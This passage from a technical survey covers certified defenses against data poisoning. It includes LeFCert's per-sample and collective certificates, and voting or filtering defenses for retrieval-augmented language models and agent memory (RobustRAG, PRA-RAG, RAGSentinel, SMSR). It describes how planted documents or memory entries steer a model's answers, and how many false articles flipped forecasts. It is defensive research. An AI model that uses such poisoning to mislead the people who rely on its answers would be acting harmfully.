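For a per-sample certificate, LeFCert checks every way to divide the altered examples between the winning class and a rival. With five classes, ten examples per class and three altered examples, it certified 96% of images as correct on CIFAR-FS, compared with 60% for Deep Partition Aggregation. On Tiered-ImageNet, the figures were 92% and 66%. Each percentage comes from only 50 test images. With five altered examples, which is half of one class, neither method certified any images.

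A variant for attackers who can alter each image only slightly still certified 48% on Tiered-ImageNet with seven altered examples, but it took more than an hour for 50 images. The other methods scored 0% in that test, but against attackers who can alter an image in any way.

The collective variant, LeFCert-C, tries every division of the budget on all the test inputs together. Lai and colleagues tested it on 500 inputs at a time, including papers from two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer. With four altered examples, the percentages of inputs certified as correct were:

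| Dataset | Correct without attack | Per-sample | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 99 | 90 | 94 |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 99 | 71 | 85 |
| Cora | 72 | 24 | 41 |
| CiteSeer | 66 | 15 | 31 |

Both columns use the same classifier, so the differences come from the certificate. The collective certificate guaranteed that between 31% and 50% of the correct predictions without a per-sample certificate would stay correct. On CIFAR-FS, LeFCert-C scores 57 points higher than FCert, but only 4 of those points come from the collective certificate, and the rest come from the better classifier. LeFCert-C took about 6 seconds on CIFAR-FS, compared with 2.4 seconds for the per-sample version.

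A tighter collective result should be possible. When the printed algorithm tests a division of the budget, it uses the assigned number of altered examples for the winning class but gives every rival class the whole remainder. An attacker who gives two examples to dogs and two to birds is treated as having four for each. The bounds also assume the worst distance for each test image separately, so the same altered example can count as far from one image and close to another. Both simplifications are safe, but they leave out some of the conflicts that a collective certificate could use.

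### Voting over retrieved documents

Many language models look up documents before they answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can plant false documents instead of poisoning the training data. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a voting defense called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. In one version, it counts how many answers contain each keyword and writes the final answer from the common keywords. A planted passage can affect only one group's answer, so it can change any keyword's count by at most one. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and provably kept 38% correct under attack.

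Xiang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the question and can plant a fixed number of passages among the results for each question. The attacker therefore chooses anew for each prediction, and counting per-sample certificates gives as strong a guarantee as a collective certificate would. If the total number of planted documents were limited instead, an attacker with 100 documents and 1,000 unrelated questions would have to choose which questions to attack, because a document reaches the model only if it resembles the question. A collective certificate could use this, but it would need a proven limit on how many questions one document can be retrieved for.

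The main 2026 methods also limit the attacker separately for each question. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, assume at most $\varepsilon$ poisoned texts among the $K$ that the system retrieves. They form every combination of $n$ texts and look for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. Clean combinations have a majority when

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

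With two poisoned texts out of ten, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 triples are, so the method would have to use pairs. The guarantee limits how far poisoning can move the combined numerical representation of the texts, but it does not prove that the answer stays the same. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters out suspicious documents instead of voting. Its proof requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned and that the poisoned ones look different from the others to a separate language model. The defender doesn't know which documents are poisoned, so cannot check the second condition for a given question.

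An attacker who poisons an AI agent's memory is closer to one who poisons training data, because the planted entries stay in place for later questions. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) assumes an attacker who plants up to $t$ entries. For each question, the defense retrieves 20 entries, answers five times, each time from a random set of five entries, and takes a majority vote. With one planted entry, each set has a 25% chance of containing it. The attack's success rate is therefore bounded by 10.4%, the chance that at least three of the five sets contain the entry. The measured rate was 8.0%. With three planted entries, the bound rises to 68.4%. These bounds apply to one question at a time, although the attacker chooses the entries only once.

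The bound of 10.4% also assumes that a harmful answer needs three votes out of five. Sharma has a language model label each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. Two malicious answers can therefore tie if the other three split two to one between correct and neither. Unless ties always go against the attacker, the safe bound is the chance that at least two sets contain the planted entry, which is 37%.

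The labels solve the wording problem that also affects phrase-level voting. When Sharma counted identical strings instead, differences in wording split the honest votes, while the malicious answers repeated the same false claim. On the same answers to 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93% of the time with string voting and 13% with labels.

In retrieval, a certificate for one or two planted documents may offer little protection, because an attacker can easily publish more. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a language model forecast events from news articles, made one forecast per article, and took the median. This worked well against one false article, but when five of about seven forecasts came from false articles, the attacker controlled the median and still flipped 40% to 52% of the final forecasts.
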